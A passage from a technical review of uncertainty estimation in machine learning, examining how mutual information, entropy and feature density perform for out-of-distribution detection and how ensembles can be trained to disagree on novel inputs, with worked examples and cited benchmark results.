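The expectation is taken over new examples from the real data source. The result therefore depends on the loss, the learning method and the rule for collecting data, details missing from the cat-and-dog classifier example. The formula works for any method that turns data into predictions, with or without Bayesian updating. Letting m grow without limit splits uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against dwelling on that split because nobody has infinite data. Estimating the fall in uncertainty for a modest m is more useful, although the model then has to simulate the new examples and may do so badly.

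This proposal keeps much of what the defenders want, since it still separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty and requires the user to state the setting. It differs mainly in dropping the old names and no longer treating MI as the reducible part.

### What MI estimates, and how badly

Under suitable assumptions, MI estimates how much infinite data would reduce the entropy of the prediction. The estimate depends on the learner's beliefs, so it can be wrong when they are. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, tosses the coin once and gets heads. It now gives heads a probability of 2/3. The entropy of this prediction is 0.637 nats and the average entropy over the posterior is 0.500, so MI is 0.137. The learner therefore expects unlimited further tosses to reduce the entropy by 0.137 nats. If the coin is fair, those tosses will instead bring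 the prediction to 50:50 and raise its entropy by 0.057 nats, to 0.693.

Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated coin flips and normally distributed measurements, starting from between one and 1,000 observations. The error was large for small samples and shrank as data accumulated. They also re-examined Wimmer and colleagues' results for small training sets, where treating all of the total entropy as reducible would apparently have been more accurate than using MI. That is plausible for data such as MNIST, where people rarely disagree about the label.

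If MI estimates the long-run fall in entropy so poorly, its success in active learning needs another explanation. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that MI is a better estimate of how much the next label will reveal about the parameters. For the coin that has come up heads once, the next toss will reveal 0.085 nats about the bias on average. MI overestimates this by 0.05 nats, but overestimates the long-run fall in entropy by 0.19. Their simulations showed the same pattern, though they do not claim that it holds everywhere.

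Active learning adds only a few labels at a time, so the short-run reduction in uncertainty is the relevant one. In their own active-learning experiments, mutual information selected better training data than total entropy, even though total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction. Mutual information had only a slight advantage when Gal and colleagues earlier tried both scores on MNIST.

MI estimates two quantities, and neither measures how unusual an input is. Bickford Smith and colleagues also criticise Kendall and Gal's influential 2017 claim that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data but aleatoric uncertainty does not. The definition of average entropy allows it to increase for such inputs, and it did increase on unfamiliar images in Xia and Bouganis's tests.

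### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, keep the distinction and object to the way current methods estimate it. Their starting point is a standard result about squared error. If someone could train a model many times, on fresh data and with fresh random seeds, its expected squared error at an input would be

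noise variance + bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of all those models' predictions, and variance is the spread of the predictions around that average. Jiménez and colleagues count both as epistemic because better models or more data could reduce them, but an ensemble's disagreement can reflect only variance. Even a network flexible enough to represent the truth would still be biased, because training on limited data requires regularisation, which pulls the network towards simpler functions.

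The missing bias turns up in the aleatoric estimate. Suppose every member of a regression ensemble predicts both a mean and a noise variance. At some input the true mean is 1 and the true noise variance is 0.01, but every member predicts a mean of 0.4. The labels' average squared distance from 0.4 is 0.01 + 0.6² = 0.37, so a member that fits this spread correctly reports a noise variance of 0.37. The ensemble overstates the noise 37-fold and reports no epistemic uncertainty. (The paper's formula for this effect measures the error from the noisy label instead of the true mean and then adds the noise again, which would count it twice.)

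Jiménez and colleagues show this with a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. In that region, it predicted substantial noise although there was almost none, and its members disagreed little.

The same experiment tested whether the ensemble captured all of the variance, using as a reference 200 networks trained with ten random seeds on each of 20 fresh data sets. A ten-member ensemble reproduced only the part of the variance that came from the seeds, which agrees with Jain and Bates's analysis. The other methods tested also gave epistemic estimates below the reference.

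They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately on held-out data. This is a sensible precaution, but no theorem guarantees the bound. Mutual information was too high for the learner that had seen one toss of a fair coin, and Fellaji and colleagues' conflictual loss makes ensemble members disagree even about images they have all learned perfectly.

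For a detector, having a score that responds to bias matters more than whether bias counts as epistemic. In the regression example, total uncertainty rises even though the members agree, because it includes the inflated noise estimate. This may be one reason why scores that include the members' own uncertainty often do better than disagreement alone. But total uncertainty responds to bias in this way only where training labels expose the misfit. The pendulum networks that Caldeira and Nord tested made the same growing error beyond their training range, where no labels could correct them.

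Alamri and colleagues add the missing error to the decomposition as a term of its own. They draw labels from the members' predictions and score the true distribution p on them with log loss. The expected score is

KL(p̄ ‖ p) + MI + average entropy

The first term is called grounding. Suppose all five members give "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture whose true label distribution, p, is 50:50. MI is zero, average entropy is 0.056 nats and grounding is 0.637 nats. Grounding measures the error even though the members agree confidently, but computing it requires p, which is unavailable when the detector is in use.

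### Do the two scores move together?

Even a sound definition is of little use if the aleatoric and epistemic scores always rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods that produce several predictions per input, including deep ensembles and dropout. For each method, it reports the rank correlation across images between average entropy, the aleatoric score, and mutual information (MI), the epistemic score. A rank correlation of 1 means that both scores put the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

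They concluded that the two formulas capture the same kind of uncertainty in practice, but correlated scores can measure different things. Height and weight, for example, are correlated across people. De Jong and colleagues prove that valid estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must correlate if the true quantities do. Ambiguous images have high aleatoric uncertainty, and they may well be rare in the training data too, which would raise their epistemic uncertainty.

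Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this objection and tried to measure the unavoidable correlation. They estimated each image's true ambiguity from the disagreement among its human annotators, then correlated this with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45, well below 0.78. This supports their conclusion but does not settle it, because estimates of ambiguity from a handful of annotators are imprecise. Imprecision lowers the measured correlation, so the unavoidable part could be larger than 0.45.

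They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the score from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was almost unrelated to annotators' disagreement. Two scores can therefore be nearly uncorrelated on these data, but this does not show that the pair measures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, since a random number would correlate even less with the network's uncertainty.

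The OOD test mixed ordinary ImageNet pictures with mildly corrupted ones, on which accuracy dropped by 27%. This is covariate shift, and under some benchmarks a detector should accept such inputs. The Mahalanobis method came first, but it had been trained to recognise exactly this level of corruption, and its lead disappeared at the next level. The method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which also relies on the density of internal features, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

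The decomposition did not help here. For many methods, the best OOD score was not a measure of disagreement. The strongest of the twelve methods was a shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers, and it did no better than an ordinary network when scored with the decomposition's terms. Kirchhof and colleagues add that average entropy and MI performed about equally well, both at detecting OOD images and at predicting annotators' disagreement. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it shows that each score also works for the task meant for the other.

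### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues proposed a more direct test: change one kind of uncertainty, hold the other constant and see which score changes. They varied epistemic uncertainty by retraining models on 1% to 100% of the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling 0% to 100% of the training labels. In each experiment they used the loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the true uncertainty.

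Each score in a good pair must track the change it is meant to detect and stay constant under the other change, which makes four checks in total. Without the second requirement, total entropy would pass as a measure of either kind of uncertainty, because it would rise in both experiments.

On four smaller data sets, the usual formulas mostly passed the tracking checks and failed the others. On ImageNet, with a deep ensemble trained from scratch, the correlations with the loss of accuracy were:

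| Score | Should track | Correlation | Should ignore | Correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | Less data | 0.974 | Label noise | 0.015 |
| Pairwise KL | Less data | 0.973 | Label noise | 0.687 |
| Variance-based score | Less data | 0.975 | Label noise | 0.635 |
| Average entropy | Label noise | 0.999 | Less data | 0.947 |

MI passed both of its checks, and average entropy failed one. This is the best evidence that MI can track a lack of data without reacting to noise, and it qualifies the claim that the aleatoric and epistemic parts can never be separated.

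A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty may need to depend on label noise. Noisy labels carry less information than clean ones, so a model trained on the same number of them should have more epistemic uncertainty. This happens in Bayesian linear regression. In the earlier case with ten features and 99 examples, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises the epistemic variance from 0.10 to 0.39.

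For class labels, MI is nearly unaffected by this. If a learner starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias and tosses the coin ten times, the MI afterward is 0.035 nats if all ten are heads and 0.040 if five are. The variance of its belief about the bias is 0.006 in the first case and 0.019 in the second. This could explain why the variance-based score reacted to label noise on ImageNet and MI did not, but it does not explain the pairwise KL result, since pairwise KL is close to twice MI when members differ only slightly.

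Average entropy fails differently depending on how the networks are trained. On the smaller data sets, average entropy rose as de Jong and colleagues added data, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. This is probably because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs (passes through the data) when there were fewer examples, which gave the networks more opportunity to memorise them and become overconfident. In both studies, average entropy changed although the ambiguity of the inputs stayed the same.

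Pretraining made the separation worse. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, MI was very small, and each score correlated strongly with the change that should not have affected it (0.90 and 0.99). They suggest that pretraining may also have affected Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet results, which relied on pretrained networks. Pretraining cannot explain all of that benchmark's results, because its CIFAR-10 networks, which de Jong and colleagues say were trained from scratch, produced two scores that were just as strongly correlated with each other.

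These experiments compare averages over whole data sets, but a detector has to rank individual inputs. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on averages does not guarantee success at ranking. A correlation also does not measure the size of a change, so an average entropy that rose from 0.500 to 0.507 in step with the loss of accuracy would fail as badly as one that doubled.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that applies to single predictions. They argue that MI and variance estimate regret, which is a prediction's expected loss minus that of the best possible prediction, and that researchers should judge these scores by how well they identify it. For the learner that has seen one toss of a fair coin, regret under log loss is 0.059 nats, less than half the MI of 0.137 nats. For the ensemble that learned a flat line,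 regret is 0.693 nats at every input, but MI is zero.

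## Is an unfamiliar input the same thing as an uncertain prediction?

A classifier can be unsure about a familiar picture and sure about a strange one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this fact in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known label fits an input, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from another distribution. A detector needs OOD uncertainty, and they argue that a classifier trained only on ID data cannot be expected to provide it. The objection also applies to mutual information (MI), because MI depends only on the probabilities of known labels.

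### A dog among cars and trucks

Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then gave it pictures of dogs. It confidently classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence had nearly the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

A hypothetical example shows how a network can make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input. Suppose a network trained to tell trucks from cars measures how boxy an outline is, on a scale b from 0 to 1, and the "truck" logit minus the "car" logit is 6b − 3. A truck with b = 1 gets a 95% probability of being a truck, and a car with b = 0 gets 5%. A dog with b = 0.9 gets 92%. Its fur and ears don't affect the prediction because those features never helped to tell trucks from cars.

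The experiment used one network, so it does not show that an ensemble would have missed the dogs. If some members measured boxiness and others detected wheels, they might disagree about a dog, which would make MI high, but they would agree if they all measured boxiness.

### Confident stripes and ambiguous photographs

The same problem appears in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues tested them on the "striped" category of the Textures collection, and several detection methods based on class probabilities or logits did about as well as chance. The networks were as confident about the stripes as about ordinary ImageNet pictures.

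Networks can also be uncertain about familiar pictures. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other in-distribution pictures. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet-1K's 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

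Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. Using the highest class probability as the score, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD pictures at the usual 95% threshold. The largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. These scores again come from single networks. MI should work better on photographs of several objects, as it should on ambiguous digits, but Li and colleagues did not report that comparison.

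### What unlimited data would settle

Their argument against MI itself assumes unlimited ID data. As the data grow, the posterior over a network's parameters shrinks towards a single setting. MI then falls to zero at every input, even though OOD inputs still exist, so it cannot measure whether an input is OOD.

One experiment took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Laplace approximation represented uncertainty about that layer's weights. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

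In a linear layer, more training data almost inevitably reduces uncertainty on OOD inputs too, because each score is a weighted sum of the features and the same weights apply to every input. Uncertainty about the weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so if the standard deviation of a score at some OOD input is 2 after 100 examples, it will be about 0.2 after 10,000. Training on more examples of dogs and trucks therefore also reduces the uncertainty in the layer's prediction for a violin.

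Even a linear layer has exceptions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that if some combination of input features is constant throughout the training data, the posterior in the corresponding direction of the weights stays the same as the prior, however much data of the same kind is added. The same thing happened in the earlier two-weight model, where training never changed one of the weights.

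Flexible models can leave much more undecided. Suppose the lead of one class over another is

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, x − 1)

and all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The second unit is off for every training example, so no amount of data reveals w₂. Let the data fix w₁ at 1, and let w₂ have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 3, the lead still has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives an MI of about 0.13 nats. With the first unit alone, MI there would be zero.

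In a Gaussian process, whether an unfamiliar input gets an uncertain prediction depends on the assumed smoothness. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the variance at a distance of 1 beyond the edge of an interval is still 0.86 even when data fill the interval completely. The RBF kernel also leaves high variance far from any finite set of observations, the case D'Angelo and Henning studied. But its functions are so smooth that knowing one completely on an interval determines it everywhere, so this variance disappears with unlimited data.

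More data therefore settle predictions outside the training distribution only when the model ties those predictions to ones inside it. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove that MI vanishes as data accumulate, but add that it "can remain large" at OOD inputs, which the training data do not constrain. Both statements can hold if the data settle only the predictions on familiar inputs. But if the parameters converge to a single setting, as Li and colleagues assume, MI vanishes on every input, including OOD ones.

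A trained ensemble need not follow either limit. Gradient descent alone leaves w₂ at its random starting value, so members would disagree at x = 3. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would gradually pull w₂ to zero in every member. More data can also improve detection. Fellaji and Pennerath found that MI failed for large networks trained on few images but worked well for large networks trained on many.

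The argument shows that MI and novelty are different quantities, since one model in which they differ is enough to prove it. MI may still be useful for detection, depending on the model and the inputs. D'Angelo and Henning suggest checking this directly by generating inputs on which the models agree and seeing whether those inputs look like training data. For an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on pairs of digits, some of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty did not look like training data.

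### Separate scores for novelty and ambiguity

If novelty and label uncertainty are different, a system can measure them separately. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues do this with a single network in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.
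2. Run the training images through it and record the features z from its last convolutional layer.
3. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class.
4. For a new input, compute the density of its features, q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z | y), where q(y) is the share of training images in class y.
5. Treat a low density as a sign of novelty. If the density is high, use the entropy of the classifier's prediction to measure ambiguity.

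The first step guards against feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. The aim is for distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(z₁, z₂) ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents small changes in an input from moving its features too far.

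The method ignores entropy when density is low because ambiguity has no clear meaning there. The true label distribution is p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x), which is undefined where p(x) is zero. For example, there is no correct probability that a dog is a truck rather than a car. Mukhoti and colleagues also explain that the Gaussians should not replace the classifier, because the mixture that best describes the features generally does not give the best class probabilities.

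On DirtyMNIST, where entropy confuses clothing with ambiguous digits, feature density separated clothing from both kinds of digit in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but not in LeNet or VGG-16, which lack residual connections. The AUROCs on photographs compare feature density with the scores of an ensemble:

| Training data | OOD data | Feature density | Ensemble MI | Ensemble total entropy |
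|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.603 |

The ImageNet row uses ResNet-50s and a three-member ensemble, and the others use Wide-ResNets and five members. In every row, a single network with a density model matched or beat the ensemble's MI with a fraction of the compute. But with VGG-16 on ImageNet, density did worse than MI (0.543 versus 0.606). Density also came last in Mucsányi and colleagues' test on mildly corrupted ImageNet pictures.

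Mutual information (MI) did well in one experiment designed to separate novelty from ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues used each method to select digits for labeling from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Networks trained on digits selected by feature density or MI became more accurate than those trained on digits selected by total entropy, which is high for ambiguous digits as well as unfamiliar ones.

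### The joint probability of input and label

Aldomà and colleagues want a model of the inputs to be part of every account of uncertainty. An ensemble estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. They would multiply it by the probability of the input itself:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Domain uncertainty is uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the training distribution, and the input density p(x) is meant to capture it. When all ensemble members confidently predict the same wrong class, a low p(x) could still indicate that the input is unfamiliar.

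Their experiment used an ensemble of five simple convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test set was 80% CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% house numbers. House numbers made up a growing share of the pictures as total entropy rose, but many CIFAR-10 pictures had equally high entropy. Mutual information was not systematically higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 pictures.

They then removed test pictures in order of uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. MI gave the weakest results, average entropy and the highest class probability did better, and an oracle that also used the true input density did best. The oracle's lead was expected, because if the true density of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 distribution is close to zero, the oracle removes them first, and the classifier is certain to get every one of them wrong.

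The test also combines two tasks, detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting ordinary mistakes. The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so in a mix of 800 familiar pictures and 200 house numbers, they would misclassify about 256 of the familiar pictures and all the house numbers. Removing either the house numbers or 200 of the misclassified familiar pictures would raise accuracy from 54% to 68%. MI's poor result therefore does not show how much of its failure came from each task.

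Aldomà and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the upper limit that an ensemble's size puts on MI. But measured disagreement is often far below that limit. In Turkoglu and colleagues' deep ensemble, the mean MI on OOD pictures was only about a quarter of the maximum. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures is a more likely cause than MI reaching its limit.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to score inputs and predictions together. For image classification, it encodes the predicted label as an extra image channel that becomes noisier as the classifier's confidence falls. Either this noise or a mismatch between the image and the label is meant to lower the score of an out-of-distribution input.

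The product does not show which factor is low, a drawback that Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge. An input with a relative density of 0.010 and a 90% probable label gets the same score, 0.009, as one with a density of 0.018 and a 50% probable label. But the first may need a check on where it came from, while the second may need a clearer picture. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the scores separate, which preserves that information.

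### Why a probable input can still be novel

Density models have failed on some simple tests. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 could give house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 pictures. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a normalizing flow, a model that computes exact densities, can fall below 0.10 on this pair of datasets. Chance would give 0.5, so a score this low means the model nearly always ranks house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 pictures.

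A common explanation is that pixel-level patterns dominate the likelihood, so the objects in the image have little effect on it. Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing two models' likelihoods or adjusting for an image's complexity. Another proposal is to train an ensemble of density models and lower an input's score when their likelihoods vary. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) instead uses a flow model to map each image back to noise and tests whether the result looks like the noise the model generates images from.

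Better training would not remove every difficulty. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that even an exact density depends on how the inputs are expressed. Suppose cubes have side lengths x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. A cube of side 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and one of side 0.9 has 1.8, so the small cube looks more unusual. If we describe the same cubes by volume, the densities become 6.7 and 0.74, and the large cube looks more unusual.

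Density can also depend on distinctions the user does not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. If both species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds treats every dog as much more unusual than any cat. A user who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats needs a coarser description, such as species.

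A detector needs the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), which does not change with the units. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with ID inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean far below 0 gives 0.921, because it rates larger numbers as less likely. But if the OOD mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the true density would still give 0.855. The example shows that the best detector depends on the OOD inputs, not that an inaccurate density model is a safer choice when they are unknown.

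One way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier with an extra "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The method works when the "other" examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later, but nobody can list those inputs in advance for a self-driving car, for example.

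Modelling features avoids some problems with modelling pixels, but a classifier's features may omit whatever makes an input novel. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on features from both ID and OOD images, to see how well a detector could do with access to the OOD data. Even with the largest network, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5% short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, but that is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

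Even when the features contain the relevant difference, a detector without OOD examples has no information about which feature directions reveal it. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one OOD set worsened detection on others. Some apparent failures are due to errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that another benchmark's OOD data included a class from the training data, and removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

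### A novelty flag or a warning of error?

The right score depends on what the user will do with it. For a classifier of cars and trucks, the two kinds of alert would ideally respond as follows:

| Input | Novelty flag | Error warning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a truck | No | No |
| Vehicle mostly hidden by a wall | No | Yes |
| Truck at night, reliably recognised | Only if changed conditions matter | No |
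| Dog | Yes | Yes |

A novelty flag is useful when the arrival of a new kind of input matters in itself. Such an input may reveal a missing class, a new camera or an untested use of the system. If the input belongs to a new class, every label the model can assign is wrong, so the flag also warns of an error.

Under covariate shift, alerts for unfamiliar inputs can differ greatly from alerts for uncertain predictions. Suppose a hospital's classifier is 95% accurate on 800 scans from its usual scanner and 90% accurate on 200 scans from a new one. A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 new scans, although the classifier is right about 180 of them, and misses 40 of the 60 errors. An engineer checking the new scanner needs these flags, but a doctor deciding which diagnoses to review needs to know which ones are probably wrong.

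Li and colleagues' own language experiments include such a case. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 95% of the new sentence pairs, which were based on image captions, passed as familiar, and BART did no better than chance as a novelty detector. But the captions data set uses the same three labels, so a score meant to warn of errors hasn't failed if BART is confident and correct there. Designers usually want predictions to stay the same when only the style or the camera changes, so those predictions are a poor way to detect the change.

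An uncertainty score used to warn of errors should include ambiguity, and Hofman and colleagues recommend matching the uncertainty measure to the task's loss. A low-confidence threshold meant to detect novel inputs will also flag many ordinary mistakes. In classifiers trained with noisy labels, *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 93.2% of errors on familiar inputs fell in the less confident half of predictions, where their scores overlapped with those of OOD inputs. Flagging these errors is useful to someone reviewing doubtful predictions, but produces false alarms for someone looking for a new class.

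## Can ensembles be trained to disagree where they should?

Ordinary training rewards ensemble members only for fitting the training data, so their disagreement on other inputs is a by-product and can be too small or occur on the wrong ones. Several methods try to control this disagreement, but each has to add an assumption, because the training data alone cannot determine how members should behave on kinds of input it does not contain.

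### A penalty for agreeing

One option is to collect unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution and penalise members that agree on them. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training). They train the first member normally. The second minimises its usual loss on the labelled data plus α times an agreement penalty on the unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty for one input is

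A = −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities of the same class. The quantity in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions differ.

Suppose the members classify cars and trucks, and the first gives an unlabelled picture of a dog a 99% probability of being a truck. The penalty is 3.92 if the second member also gives 99%, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 0.02 if it gives 1%, so training pushes the second member towards "car".

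The unlabelled set may also contain ordinary trucks. For a truck that appears once with its label and once without, the second member minimises −ln p₂ + αA, and the lowest point is at p₂ = 0.99 / [0.98(1 + α)]:

| α | Second member's probability of "truck" | MI on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

A small α keeps the members agreeing on the truck, because the labelled copy counts for more. The dog has no labelled copy, so even a small α pushes the members to disagree on it.

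Pagliardini and colleagues trained a four-member D-BAT ensemble on five CIFAR-10 classes, with α set to 0.2 and the other five classes as unlabelled data, and tested it on OOD pictures from CIFAR-100. An ordinary deep ensemble often gave its predicted class more than 90% probability, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 70%. On the familiar classes, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy was 91.2% and the deep ensemble's was 92%. The comparison does not measure how well a threshold would separate OOD pictures from familiar ones.

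The second member can also take a shortcut if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell from the training pictures. It can copy the first member's answers on pictures that look like training data and reverse them on the rest. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the members do not learn varied features in this case. Such an ensemble would disagree on inputs that resemble the unlabelled set, but might still agree on other kinds of novel input.

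Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, aimed instead for a classifier that keeps working when the data change. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can succeed by using either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head fits the labelled data, and a penalty makes the heads' predictions statistically independent across the unlabelled pictures. Lee and colleagues preferred independence to opposition because a classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same features.

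The penalty is the mutual information (MI) between two heads' predictions across many pictures. A low value means that knowing one head's answers does not help predict the other's. The MI used as a detection score is different because it compares members on a single input.

On bird photographs where every training waterbird appeared over water and every training landbird over land, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. DivDis used 16 labelled pictures from the new distribution to choose the better head, so this result concerns accuracy rather than detection. Independence would be a weak goal for a detector, because two confident heads that independently split their predictions evenly between two classes agree on half of the pictures by chance.

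### False labels and early stopping

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, designed their method for detection. They imagine a hospital that collects unlabelled X-rays all week and then checks the batch for a new disease. The procedure is:

1. Start every member from a classifier already trained on the labelled data.
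2. Assign each member a different class, and give that label to every unlabelled input.
3. Fine-tune the member on the labelled data and the falsely labelled batch together.
4. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out familiar inputs.

This resembles the conflictual loss, but the false labels apply only to the unlabelled batch. In one experiment, the familiar inputs were CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, with about 4,000 labelled pictures per class. The unlabelled batch held 2,500 more pictures of these classes and 2,500 of other classes, such as dogs and ships. The member assigned "bird" trains on about 500 cats from the batch labelled "bird" and about 4,000 other cats labelled "cat". The false labels on familiar pictures are therefore noise, which networks usually learn late in training. The 2,500 novel pictures have no correctly labelled counterparts,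 so the member learns to label them "bird" first.

Early stopping uses this delay. If training stops at the right moment, the "bird" member labels a novel ship a bird and the "deer" member labels it a deer, while both still label a familiar cat correctly. With further training, the members would also learn the false labels on familiar pictures and disagree about those too. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a two-layer network on data in well-separated clusters.

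An obvious alternative is to train one classifier to tell the labelled set from the unlabelled batch. Țifrea and colleagues tested this as well, also with early stopping, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Familiar data | Novel data | Ordinary ensemble | Single classifier | Regularised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the CIFAR-10 classes | The other half | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
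| Half the CIFAR-100 classes | The other half | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Half the house-number digits | The other half | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The single classifier was enough to detect pictures very different from the familiar classes, but ensemble disagreement worked better than the single classifier when the novel classes resembled the familiar ones. The regularised ensemble had three members and the ordinary one had five.

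The disagreement score was the average distance between pairs of predictions, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. With five regularised members, disagreement had a mean AUROC of 0.94 over six tests, compared with 0.77 for total entropy. With an ordinary ensemble, disagreement had 0.86 and total entropy had 0.87. Disagreement can therefore be a much better score than total entropy if the members have been trained to disagree specifically on out-of-distribution inputs.

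The largest gap came with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, where total entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36. Total entropy probably did poorly because it is only 1.61 nats for a novel picture when five members each put all their probability on a different class. A familiar picture can exceed this if the members spread their probability over many of the 100 classes. MI would be at its maximum for that novel picture, but Țifrea and colleagues did not report it.

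*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) applies a similar idea to training with partly labelled data. It gives several heads different biases on the unlabelled inputs and treats the inputs they disagree on as probable outliers.

### Random functions that training cannot remove

Other methods need no examples of novel inputs. Osband and colleagues proposed randomised prior functions in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), to help learning agents explore. Each member is the sum of a trainable network g and a fixed random network r:

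fₘ(x) = gₘ(x) + β rₘ(x)

The constant β sets the size of the random part. Suppose β is 1 and the target at a training input is 1. If one member's random network outputs 2 there and another's outputs −1, their trainable parts must learn to output −1 and 2. If the random networks output −1 and 3 at an unfamiliar input, and the trainable parts still output −1 and 2, the members predict −2 and 5.

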